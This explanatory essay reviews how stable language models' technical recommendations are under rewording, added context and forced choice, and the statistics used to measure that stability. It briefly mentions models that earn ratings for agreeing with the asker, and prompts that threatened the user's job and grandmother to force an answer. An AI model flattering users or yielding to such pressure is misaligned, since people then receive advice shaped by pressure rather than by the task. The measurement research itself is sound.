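# How stable are language models' technical recommendations when the framing changes or popularity is set aside?

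## When is a changed recommendation inconsistent?

Software developers ask large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for technical advice, such as which programming language to learn, which library to install, or which database to run. When asked "What is the best programming language?", a model usually names one and lists reasons. The name can change when someone rewords the question, mentions what other people use, rules out popularity as a reason, or asks for working code instead of an opinion. Some of these changes would be faults in an adviser, but a competent adviser should make others, so anyone measuring how stable the advice is needs a rule for telling them apart.

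The question "What is the best programming language?" doesn't specify a task, a user or a standard of "best". Opper's *What is the best programming language?* polled six models, each of which had to choose from a list of eight languages. Four chose Python, which is easy to read and write, and two chose Rust, which is designed for fast software and has a compiler that rejects many memory errors before the program runs. The models mostly agreed about the facts but used different criteria. GPT-5.4 chose Python for productivity and readability, though it conceded that Rust may be the better choice for safety. Grok 4.1 Fast chose Rust for speed and memory safety, though it granted that Python is easier. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria included Python's place in popularity rankings. Sonar Pro wrote that no language is best for every use but still picked Rust. Each model voted once, so the poll is not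 evidence about stability, but it does show that models have to supply their own criteria to answer the question.

Developer surveys do not identify a single best language either. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), Rust had the highest share of recent users who wanted to keep using it (72%), while Python had the highest share of all respondents who wanted to use it in the coming year (39%). The most used language also varies by source. ITmedia's *2026年「よく使うプログラミング言語」ランキングTOP 10* (2026), a Japanese comparison of three large developer surveys, lists JavaScript first at Stack Overflow (62%), Python first at the toolmaker JetBrains (65%) and TypeScript first by monthly contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers also recommend things for different reasons. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 17% named reliability, performance and stability and 16% named productivity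 or saved time, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026).

A request for the "best programming language" leaves out what the software is for. A human consultant would ask, but a model that doesn't ask must assume some default. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in research questions. It compared the first and final versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had put to a research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes a report. In 176 cases, the final version included information missing from the first, and in a third of those cases this included a requirement for the answer, such as the criteria for judging it. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from benchmark questions, the three agents they tested often went ahead without asking, and their searches relied less on the user's words and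 more on what the models had learned in training. The study covered only research questions, and the logs came from only three people.

Asking users for their criteria only partly helps, because they do not always have them ready to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a recommendation benchmark on which all five models scored highly when given the user's full preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when clarifying questions could recover every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences took more than a question to bring out.

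### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a number, the logit, for every token that could come next. A formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the temperature T sets how strongly the probabilities favour the highest logit. The software draws one token according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats. If "Python" has a probability of 0.6 and "Rust" 0.3, the same prompt will yield both answers on different runs. So when two differently worded prompts get different answers, the wording may not be the cause.

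The logits depend on the model's parameters, which its developers set in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A model trained on many pages recommending Python for data analysis will, other things equal, give "Python" a high probability after a question about data analysis. In post-training, the developers tune the model on example answers, ratings and rewards so that it behaves as an assistant. Answers can earn high ratings for being well argued, but also for agreeing with the person asking. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this can change the final choice because the reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

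*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model must answer with a single token, the rule above is exactly the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for describing how people choose among options. The logits take the place of utilities and measure the default preference that a model brings "before it reasons". The equivalence does not directly apply to a recommendation that follows several paragraphs of argument, because that is not a one-token choice.

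### What "preference" means for a model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. In its example, how a person ranks a batch of wood against a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences in this sense. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and that a machine can at most behave as if it had them. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Functionalists hold that a preference is whatever plays a certain causal role in producing behaviour, so a machine could have one.

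The philosopher Francesco Guala takes preferences to be tendencies to choose that depend on the chooser's beliefs and that quite different inner mechanisms can produce, a view he defends against both behaviourism and mentalism. Something close to this is enough for studying language models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preferences" to mean dispositions to choose one thing over another, which leaves aside whether models are conscious. On this usage, a model prefers Python if it tends to name or use Python rather than an alternative over some range of prompts, and this doesn't imply that the model wishes for anything. Because preferences depend on beliefs, a recommendation can change while the preference behind it stays the same. An adviser who recommends Python to a beginner and Rust to someone writing a device driver may have a constant preference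 for whatever suits the job, but different beliefs about the job in each case.

A model's stated preference is the recommendation it gives when asked for an opinion or a ranking. Its revealed preference is the choice it makes when doing the task, such as the language it writes code in. If a model ranks Rust first and then writes a program in Python, the two preferences differ, but they need not contradict each other if the ranking was about languages in general and the program was a short script.

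Some researchers have used "revealed" more loosely. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse a general principle, then had them choose between two options in an invented scenario, and counted the second answer as revealed. Wang and colleagues object that the model faced no actual choice in that scenario. In their own experiments, twenty models had to write their choice on the first line and then start the chosen task. The stricter usage suits programming because a model makes its choice by writing the code.

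### Changes of wording and changes of question

A changed recommendation is inconsistent when the wording of the question changes but the facts and criteria stay the same. "Which programming language is best?" and "What's the best language to program in?" mean the same thing, so a consistent adviser should recommend the same language for both. Adding or removing a fact or a criterion creates a different question, such as "Which language is best for firmware on a chip with 64 kilobytes of memory?" or "Which is best if popularity does not count?" A consistent adviser should then give an answer that fits the new question, whether or not it matches the old one.

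A model can fail by never changing its recommendation. One that recommends Python for data analysis, firmware and an operating-system kernel would get a perfect score on any test that only counts changed answers. A model that refuses to commit can also avoid being marked inconsistent. Gu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of their general questions on average, although it did choose in concrete scenarios. They had to exclude it from the comparison because it had no stated position to check its choices against.

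Their study also shows what happens when one measure combines the two kinds of change. In one item GPT-4.1 accepted that one may sacrifice one life to save five, and had a car swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of five. When there were two people in the car's new path, it no longer had the car swerve. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but the change in stakes made it a different question. In another item the model played a person choosing a partner. It chose the more attractive candidate as "Peter" and the better-paid one as "Kate", although the candidates' looks and incomes were described in the same terms. Strictly, a fact changed here too, but the model had endorsed the general principle that people put attractiveness before financial success, which doesn't depend on the chooser's gender. The second case is therefore much better evidence of inconsistency than the first. The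 average deviation (0.371 for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 1) combines both kinds of case, and Gu and colleagues do not claim that sensitivity to context is bad in itself.

It isn't always easy to tell whether a changed recommendation is inconsistent, because a new framing can add relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a visitor who would rather stay for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor learned something about the host from the extra option. Similarly, adding COBOL to a list of languages suggests that the project involves a bank's old mainframe. "My team likes Go" may be social pressure, or it may mean that the team already knows Go, which is relevant to the choice.

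Two questions that look equivalent may be equivalent only under a certain assumption. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's wishes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two forms: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another (figures invented here), and both had the same price, the second would have to become $50 cheaper to be as attractive as the first. The models' answers to the two forms often conflicted, and did so too persistently for variation between calls to explain. The conflict is an inconsistency if we assume, as economists commonly do, that an offer's worth is the item's worth minus its price.

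### A worked example

Suppose an adviser judges programming languages on three criteria: ease of use; speed and safety; and ecosystem, meaning the libraries, tools and community around a language. The weights and scores below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 0.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Speed and safety | 0.35 | 4 | 9 |
| Ecosystem | 0.40 | 10 | 7 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.65 | 6.95 |

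Python wins with a total of 0.25 × 9 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.40 × 10 = 7.65, against 6.95 for Rust. The user then says that ecosystem should not count. The remaining weights add up to 0.60, so we divide each by 0.60 to make them total 1 again, which gives 0.417 for ease and 0.583 for speed and safety. Rust now wins with 6.92, against 6.08 for Python.

The recommendation changed from Python to Rust even though the adviser's scores for both languages stayed the same. Python is still a 9 for ease and Rust still a 9 for speed and safety, and the adviser still weights ease against speed and safety at 25 to 35. At that ratio, Python wins whenever ecosystem carries more than about 22% of the weight, so an adviser who still recommended Python after the user excluded ecosystem would be inconsistent. If the user had only rephrased the question, the same change would mean that a weight or score had shifted with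 the wording, and nothing in the request would justify that.

If the adviser sampled its answers using the totals as logits at a temperature of 1, it would name Python in about 67% of them before the change and about 30% after it. Comparing one answer from before the change with one from after could easily show no flip, or a flip in the wrong direction.

A model may not have a fixed weight for each criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fixed weights as one account of how people combine partial preferences into an overall one. On a rival account, people construct the overall preference when asked, under the influence of the framing, and the separate reasons are often rationalisations after the fact. A model's stated reasons could also be rationalisations. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated which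 relative weights on a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferred decision would best explain the medical decisions of GPT-5 and two other models, then asked the models what weights they would use. All three had trouble describing the weights that explained their own decisions. The study covered medical decisions rather than software ones, but it gives a reason to doubt that the criteria a model lists under a recommendation reveal the weights behind it.

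### Where a recommendation can come from

When a model recommends Python, it may have weighed the merits of the languages for the task, repeated the name that most often follows such questions in its training text, or deferred to what the user or a majority seems to favour. Under ordinary conditions, all three can produce the same recommendation with the same reasons, and they can be distinguished only when the prompt changes. A recommendation based on merits should depend on the task and the criteria, not on the phrasing. A model that repeats the common name would keep recommending it even when the stated criteria count against it. A model that defers would switch after the user voices an opinion or cites a majority without adding any fact about the task.

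The processes can also mix. Training text contains experienced developers' arguments as well as their habits, so a model that repeats a common conclusion may be repeating a sound one. A user's opinion also sometimes reflects facts about the project that the user never stated.

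## How is the stability of a recommendation measured?

Models sample their answers, so a model can answer the same question differently each time, and different answers to two wordings are only weak evidence that the wording mattered. To show that a framing matters, an experimenter has to show that answers differ more between the two framings than between repeated runs of one framing, and that just any rewording would not have had the same effect. Most of the methods for doing this come from research on political opinions, moral dilemmas and consumer choices. None of the measurements in this section concern programming tools, so the methods apply to technical recommendations better than the numbers do.

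### Running the experiment

The experimenter first chooses a list of options, such as Python, Rust, Go and Java, and keeps it the same in every version of the question, since an extra option can itself carry information about the project. The experimenter then writes matched versions that differ in only one respect. Version A might ask which language is best for a small command-line tool, and version B might ask the same thing after telling the model that it is an experienced software engineer. Adding a deadline to version B as well would make it a different question.

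Each version is then sent to the model many times, in a new session each time. Within one conversation, the model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier ones, so the answers are not independent. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) put the 62 statements of a political questionnaire to five models in three languages, four times each, sending every statement in a separate call with no history. They also recorded the exact model version that answered each call, because a model's behaviour can change while its public name stays the same. They set the temperature to 0.5. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, and counting those repeats as separate observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

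Models can also favour whichever option comes first, or a particular label such as "A". In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to choose between pairs of items. To control for these biases, they showed each pair in both orders, labelled the items with randomly drawn letters, and used four versions of the instructions. Shuffling stops a position bias from helping one option, but it doesn't remove the bias from the answers. A model that always picks the first option will choose Python and Rust equally often, which looks like sampling noise. Experimenters should therefore record each option's position and check whether it predicts the choice.

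The last step is to extract the choice from each response. If the model has to return a label, a program can extract it. For free answers, researchers need a rule for classifying replies such as "I'd lean towards Python, though Rust is excellent", and should set it before looking at the results. They also need a rule for non-answers. Chawla and colleagues discard any output that doesn't contain one of the two labels. This does little harm when such outputs are rare, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues lost only 9 of 3,720 planned calls. But if a model declines to choose in 30% of its answers to one version and none of its answers to the other, discarding the refusals hides a large effect, and it would be better to count "no choice" as an answer.

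### Subtracting resampling noise

In an invented example, a model picks Python in 70% of its answers to version A of a prompt and Rust in 30%, but picks Python in 25% of its answers to version B and Rust in 75%. The flip rate is the chance that a random answer to A and a random answer to B name different languages. Resampling noise is the chance that two random answers to the same version differ in this way.

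| Pair of answers | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|
| One from A, one from B | 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% |
| Both from A | 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% |
| Both from B | 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% |

The raw flip rate is 60%, but the average disagreement within a version is 39.75%, so the change of framing adds about 20 points. Attributing the full 60% to the framing would overstate its effect by a factor of about three.

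With two options, this excess always equals the square of the change in either option's share: here 0.45² = 0.2025. With more options, it is half the sum of the squared changes:

excess = ½ Σ_i (p_i − q_i)²

where p_i and q_i are the shares of option i under the two versions. The excess is zero when the shares are identical, and 100 points when the model always says Python under one version and always Rust under the other. When estimating the noise from real answers, one should pair only different answers, because an answer always agrees with itself.

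Squaring makes moderate changes look small. If Python's share fell from 55% to 45%, the excess would be only one percentage point, even though the most common recommendation would have changed. Comparing only the most common answer counts a fall from 51% to 49% as a complete reversal but misses a fall from 95% to 55%. The simplest remedy is to report the shares alongside the corrected flip rate.

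### Small samples and whole rankings

Shares estimated from a few answers are imprecise. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share, and it behaves well for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. If a share p of n answers name Python, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 Python answers out of 20, it runs from 48% to 85%, and for 5 out of 20, from 11% to 47%. So even a fall from 70% to 25% only just separates the two intervals when each version has 20 answers. (A direct test of the difference is somewhat more sensitive than checking for overlap.) The formula is most useful when a model gives the same answer every time. After ten Python answers out of ten, the usual textbook interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which would mean that the model could never say anything else. The Wilson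 interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Such an interval covers only the noise in one prompt. A thousand answers to a question about command-line tools would make it very narrow, but we would learn nothing about the model's recommendations for web servers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured these two kinds of uncertainty separately. They checked how much a result varied across the four runs, and they redrew the set of questions at random 10,000 times to see how much the result depended on a few of them.

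If the model returns a whole ranking, Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It takes every pair of options and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite orders, assuming no ties. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Suppose a model ranks Python, Rust, Go and Java in that order, and after a rewording puts Rust ahead of Python. One of the six pairs has changed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if Go and Java had swapped places instead, although a user who wanted one recommendation would never notice that swap. An experiment on recommendations should therefore report the top choice separately.

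Rankings also need to be checked for noise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ranked their five models by political score and found that four or five of the ten pairs reversed between English and either Spanish or French, depending on the language and the scale. That corresponds to a tau of 0.2 or 0, which indicates little or no agreement between the rankings. But some of the models were nearly tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.064 points apart on one English scale, and models that close could change places between runs. Computing tau between repeated rankings under the same framing shows how much the order changes even when the framing doesn't.

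### The paraphrase control

A shift can pass every check for resampling noise and still depend on how the questions happen to be worded. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.125 points further to the right in Spanish than in English. This shift was more than twice its standard deviation across runs (0.979) and stayed positive in at least 95% of the redrawn sets of questions. When they replaced the official Spanish questionnaire with a machine translation of the English one, the shift was still to the right, at 2.656 points.

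They then paraphrased the questionnaires in each language by machine-translating them into German and back, which altered 53 of the 62 English statements and 57 of the Spanish ones. GPT-3.5's shift between the paraphrased versions was −0.031.

The language of the question may still have had an effect. GPT-3.5's shift between English and French fell from +4.781 to +2.594 under paraphrase but remained clearly positive. Four of the five models moved to the left in Spanish under paraphrase, whereas only Mistral Large had clearly done so with the official wording. The control does undermine the specific claim that Spanish moves GPT-3.5 to the right. However, translating a statement into German and back can change its meaning. In English alone, this moved the economic scores of four models by between 0.906 and 2.469 points, about as much as the Spanish effect under test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues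 do not attribute those movements purely to wording, because they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions.

The control for the Python and Rust experiment would use several rewordings of version A and several of version B, with only the B versions mentioning the engineer's role. If Python's share stayed between 65% and 75% across the A versions and between 20% and 30% across the B versions, the role would convincingly explain the difference. If the A versions alone ranged from 30% to 80%, the original fall to 25% could be due as much to the specific wording as to the role.

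### Forced choice and open answers

In the measurements described so far, the model had to pick from a list. Users rarely ask that way, and the format can change the answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this effect in the Political Compass Test, the questionnaire that Levy Yeyati and colleagues later used. Respondents strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each of 62 statements, and have no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model choose one of these answers.

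Without such a prompt, many models didn't choose. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, and four never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. Harsher prompts made some models choose but not others. The harshest said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother if the model didn't choose. The two GPT-4 versions almost never complied, and the Llama 2 models chose when plainly instructed to but stopped when the prompt included threats.

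Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post about each statement, while still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the results as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human readers in at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the formats themselves must have shifted the answers, although the experiment doesn't show which format came closer to a settled view.

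Free-text answers were also unstable. Across ten versions of the free-text prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 statements and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 across ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice prompt. The temperature was zero throughout, so sampling noise doesn't explain the contradictions. These models are now several generations old, so the counts are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

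*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses forced choice because it gives a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons, though it acknowledges that the format loses the richness of open-ended answers. There is a good case for using both formats to study technical recommendations. A developer who asks an open question may get "Python for the prototype, Rust for the parser" or a question about the project, and either can be more useful than one name from a list. An experimenter who needs ten thousand answers will probably have to use the list, but can ask a subset of the questions in open form and check whether the choices agree. Refusals are likely to be less of a problem than with political questions, because companies have less reason to train a model to stay neutral about programming languages.

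### Building a ranking from pairs

One ranking of thirty libraries doesn't show whether the model strongly prefers the first to the second or barely distinguishes them. Many researchers therefore ask the model to choose between two options at a time and calculate a ranking from its choices. The calculation requires a statistical model of how choices arise, and two are standard.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a score θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

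P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j))

This is the softmax formula for two options at a temperature of 1. If Python beats Rust in 70% of comparisons, Python's score is about 0.85 higher.

In the Thurstone model, each option's value varies from one comparison to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher value on that occasion wins. The probability is

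P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Both models assume one hidden ranking plus noise, and experimenters can test what follows from this. The ranking must be transitive, so if Python is above Rust and Rust is above Go, Python is above Go. In single answers, noise can still produce a cycle in which Go beats Python. Suppose Python beats Rust 70% of the time and Rust beats Go 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that Python beats Go about 84% of the time. Even with this transitive ranking, asking each of the three questions once will produce a cycle about 15% of the time, so an occasional cycle is no evidence of incoherence.

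Repeated answers allow a stricter test called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks Python over Rust at least half the time and Rust over Go at least half the time, it should pick Python over Go at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. If the larger rate is 70%, picking Python over Go only 55% of the time would break the rule without producing a cycle.

### One hidden ranking or several?

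In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that a single ranking describes large models' preferences well. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, in both orders. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated values.

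The fitted Thurstone model predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones, and cycles fell below 1% in the largest. The largest models also tended to follow the ranking in open answers. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with questions they had translated, rephrased, given typing errors or new option labels, or placed after long software-engineering logs. The fitted values correlated strongly across all versions.

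Those correlations are weaker evidence of stability when the options are close. The 500 outcomes include receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, which almost any wording will leave in the same order, so the correlation can be high even if neighbours in the ranking often swap places. Pooling the two presentation orders also makes a model that always picks the first option seem indifferent, when it is responding to position.

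Chawla and colleagues challenge the idea that a model's choices reflect a single ranking. They had seven models compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated the shortfall that one ranking plus noise would produce. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained significant when they compared only answers to the same prompt in the same order, so wording and position cannot explain it. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 to about 9 percentage points, and a difference at the low end would not matter to someone choosing a tool.

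Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can account for the violations. That holds if the noise is equal for every option, but a single ranking can break the rule if the variances differ, as Mazeika and colleagues allow. In an invented example, Python has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 9, while Go has a mean of 1.0 and Java a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.25. Python beats Go 51% of the time and Go beats Java 92% of the time, but Python beats Java only 64% of the time. Unequal variances cannot produce a cycle in the majority choices, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. A cycle is therefore stronger evidence against a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced one when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored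 sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Their explanation is that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. Social choice theorists have long known that such a mix can produce cycles. As an invented example, suppose a model draws its answers equally often from three rankings, one by ease of learning (Python, Go, Rust), one for server programs (Go, Rust, Python) and one by how much users like each language (Rust, Python, Go). Python then ranks above Go two times in three, Go above Rust two times in three, and Rust above Python two times in three. Any three rankings with this pattern produce the same cycle. A user sees only one answer, which could come from any of the three rankings.

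To test the idea, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings and treated some answers as coin flips. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It needed almost five rankings to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it needed one ranking for the same dilemmas but about three for jokes. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking was enough or very nearly enough.

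The mixture does not explain every violation. In the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B broke strong stochastic transitivity by about 3 points more than noise predicts, although the fit gave it a single ranking. No one has independently confirmed the fitted rankings, for example by examining the models' reasoning or internal activity, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look much the same. Several rankings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values. The fit needed about three rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, a question with right answers. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main one placed it 41st. This looks like patchy knowledge, and a model with patchy knowledge of two libraries might waver between them in the same way.

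Ford and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked for prices in two forms, repeated each question 15 times, and gave every flight, apartment and hotel room the dollar value that best fitted the answers. Five of the six models failed the test of a single set of values in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth failed in four. The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The choice shifted much less often than the values did, with the two forms of the question clearly favouring opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons.

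These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Mazeika and colleagues measured how well a single ranking predicts choices among very different outcomes, while the other two groups tested whether choices fit a ranking exactly. A ranking can predict most choices and still fail an exact test. The failures may occur mostly between options of similar value. Ford and colleagues note that people's intransitive choices tend to occur there, though nobody has shown the same for these models. If it is true of them, a fitted ranking of programming languages would be dependable for Python against COBOL in data analysis, but much less so for Go against Rust in a web service. Developers are more likely to want advice on the second kind of choice. An experimenter who fits a ranking should hold back some pairs, report how often the ranking predicts the model's choices between them, and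 look separately at the pairs where those choices split almost evenly.

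## How much do wording and context change the advice?

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) directly measured how wording and project context affect the choice of developer tools. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses a language model to read a project's files, install packages and write code. The 100 prompts consisted of five phrasings for each of 20 categories of tool, such as databases, payments and testing, and none named a tool. Ong and Vikati ran the agent on three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) in four new projects: a web app built with Next.js, a browser-only app built with React, a Python data service and a command-line tool. Not every category suited every project. They ran each prompt three times, starting from a clean copy of the project. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained an identifiable main pick.

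Ong and Vikati report an average stability of 76% across phrasings. They give no formula, but they sort the categories into bands labelled 5/5, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5 or less. Stability is therefore probably the share of the five phrasings that led to the category's most common tool, although the bands would then allow an average of at most 74%. On this reading, two phrasings drawn at random would favour different tools about 40% of the time across all 20 categories, rather than 24%, because even when four of the five phrasings agree, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree.

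Some of that disagreement is resampling noise. When the same model answered the same prompt in the same project, all three runs gave the same tool for 73% of prompts, and two of the three did for 25%. So two runs of an identical prompt disagreed about 19% of the time. The noise varied a lot between categories, and it didn't always match the effect of phrasing:

| Category | Phrasings that agree | Prompts with the same tool in all three runs |
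|---|---|---|
| Automated build and release (CI/CD) | 5 of 5 | 93% |
| Authentication | 5 of 5 | 60% |
| Package manager | 3 of 5 | 93% |
| Caching | 2 of 5 or fewer | 47% |
| Real-time updates | 2 of 5 or fewer | 40% |

For caching and real-time updates, noise could explain much of the apparent effect of phrasing. The clearest case of a real effect is package managers, where the agent nearly always gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated but changed it between prompts. In both the Next.js and the React project, each of the three models picked pnpm in exactly 60% of its answers, as we would expect if three of the five phrasings always led to pnpm and the other two never did. Ong and Vikati nonetheless list package managers among the categories that rephrasing affects least.

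The five phrasings of a category did not always describe the same task. "Add user authentication" is an instruction to do the job, while "add auth - recommend whatever works best for this stack" is a request for a recommendation. If the agent's choices differ between these two prompts, the change of task could be the cause.

The picks are also uncertain because Claude Code extracted them from its own responses. Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions, and about 85% were accurate. If mistakes were independent and occurred at that rate, three identical answers would all be labeled correctly only 61% of the time. The observed agreement was 73%, so the mistakes are probably either rarer than the sample suggests or the same each time. The 357 responses without an identifiable pick were left out of the rankings, but 136 of them were clarifying questions, which can be the best response to a vague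 request.

The study's publisher, Amplifying (2026), sells tool makers measurements of when coding agents choose their products, along with advice on how to respond. It therefore gains if vendors believe that agents' picks matter. This interest wouldn't obviously push the stability figure up or down, and anyone can recalculate the figure from the public prompts and raw responses.

### Picks that follow the project

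The agent's picks varied widely between projects. For deployment, it always chose the hosting service Vercel in the two JavaScript web projects, but chose its competitor Railway in 82% of answers for the Python service. For authentication, it chose the NextAuth.js library in 91% of answers for the Next.js app, but always wrote its own code for the Python service. Ong and Vikati conclude that context matters more than phrasing.

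But changing the project changes the question, so these differences are not inconsistencies. Some were almost inevitable, as when the agent recommended the FastAPI framework for a service already built on FastAPI. Ong and Vikati also don't put the two effects on a common scale, such as a flip rate between projects with the noise subtracted. Their results show that the agent uses what it can see of the project, as a competent adviser should, but not whether it would also respond to context that has no bearing on the choice.

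The three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories when Ong and Vikati compared them within one language ecosystem. This figure seems generous because it doesn't count database libraries as a disagreement, even though their tables show that in the Next.js project Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time and Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. When each category is counted separately in each project, the three models agreed in 38 of 54 cases, or 70%. All three come from Anthropic, so their agreement is weak evidence that a pick is right. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) found that Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex shared a top choice in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those, the choice was to write custom code.

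It can be hard to say whether a change affects only the wording. In another study, Amplifying put the same tool questions to agents in English and in Chinese, always from a US internet address. Chinese vendors' share of answers rose from about 1% in English to 32.5% in Chinese for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and from 3% to 49.3% for GLM-5.2, another Beijing model. A translation adds no stated fact, but the language is evidence about where the user's customers are and which services they can reach. Inferring from the language that the user is in China would be wrong for a Chinese-speaking developer in California. When asked in Chinese, the models also began to give separate advice for users inside and outside China, a sensible way to handle the uncertainty.

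### Context that leaves the facts alone

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant context changes a model's choices when the facts stay fixed. Five models chose which of two countries had, for example, better vibes or a higher life expectancy. They chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no writing task. The experiment covered 15 countries and six traits, with every question repeated 20 times in each context.

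Trhlik and colleagues tested whether changing the context changed which country a model favored across the 105 possible pairs of countries. They ran the test for every combination of five models, six traits and ten pairs of contexts, 300 in all. One combination, for example, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging life expectancy for a news article and for a Reddit post. Their main result is that the two contexts led to a statistically significant difference in winners in 37% of the combinations.

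The comparison with paraphrase covered only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Context made a significant difference in 22 of its 60 cells (37%), paraphrase in 3 of 30 (10%), and a change of temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% of cells would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so temperature had no visible effect. The paraphrase result is weak evidence of an effect, because if paraphrase did nothing and the cells were independent, three or more of the 30 would still pass about one time in five.

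This supports the claim that context matters more than phrasing, at least for one model. It doesn't show that context is nearly four times as strong, because the share of cells measures how often differences were detectable, not how large they were. With 20 repeats of 105 comparisons, even a small shift can be significant.

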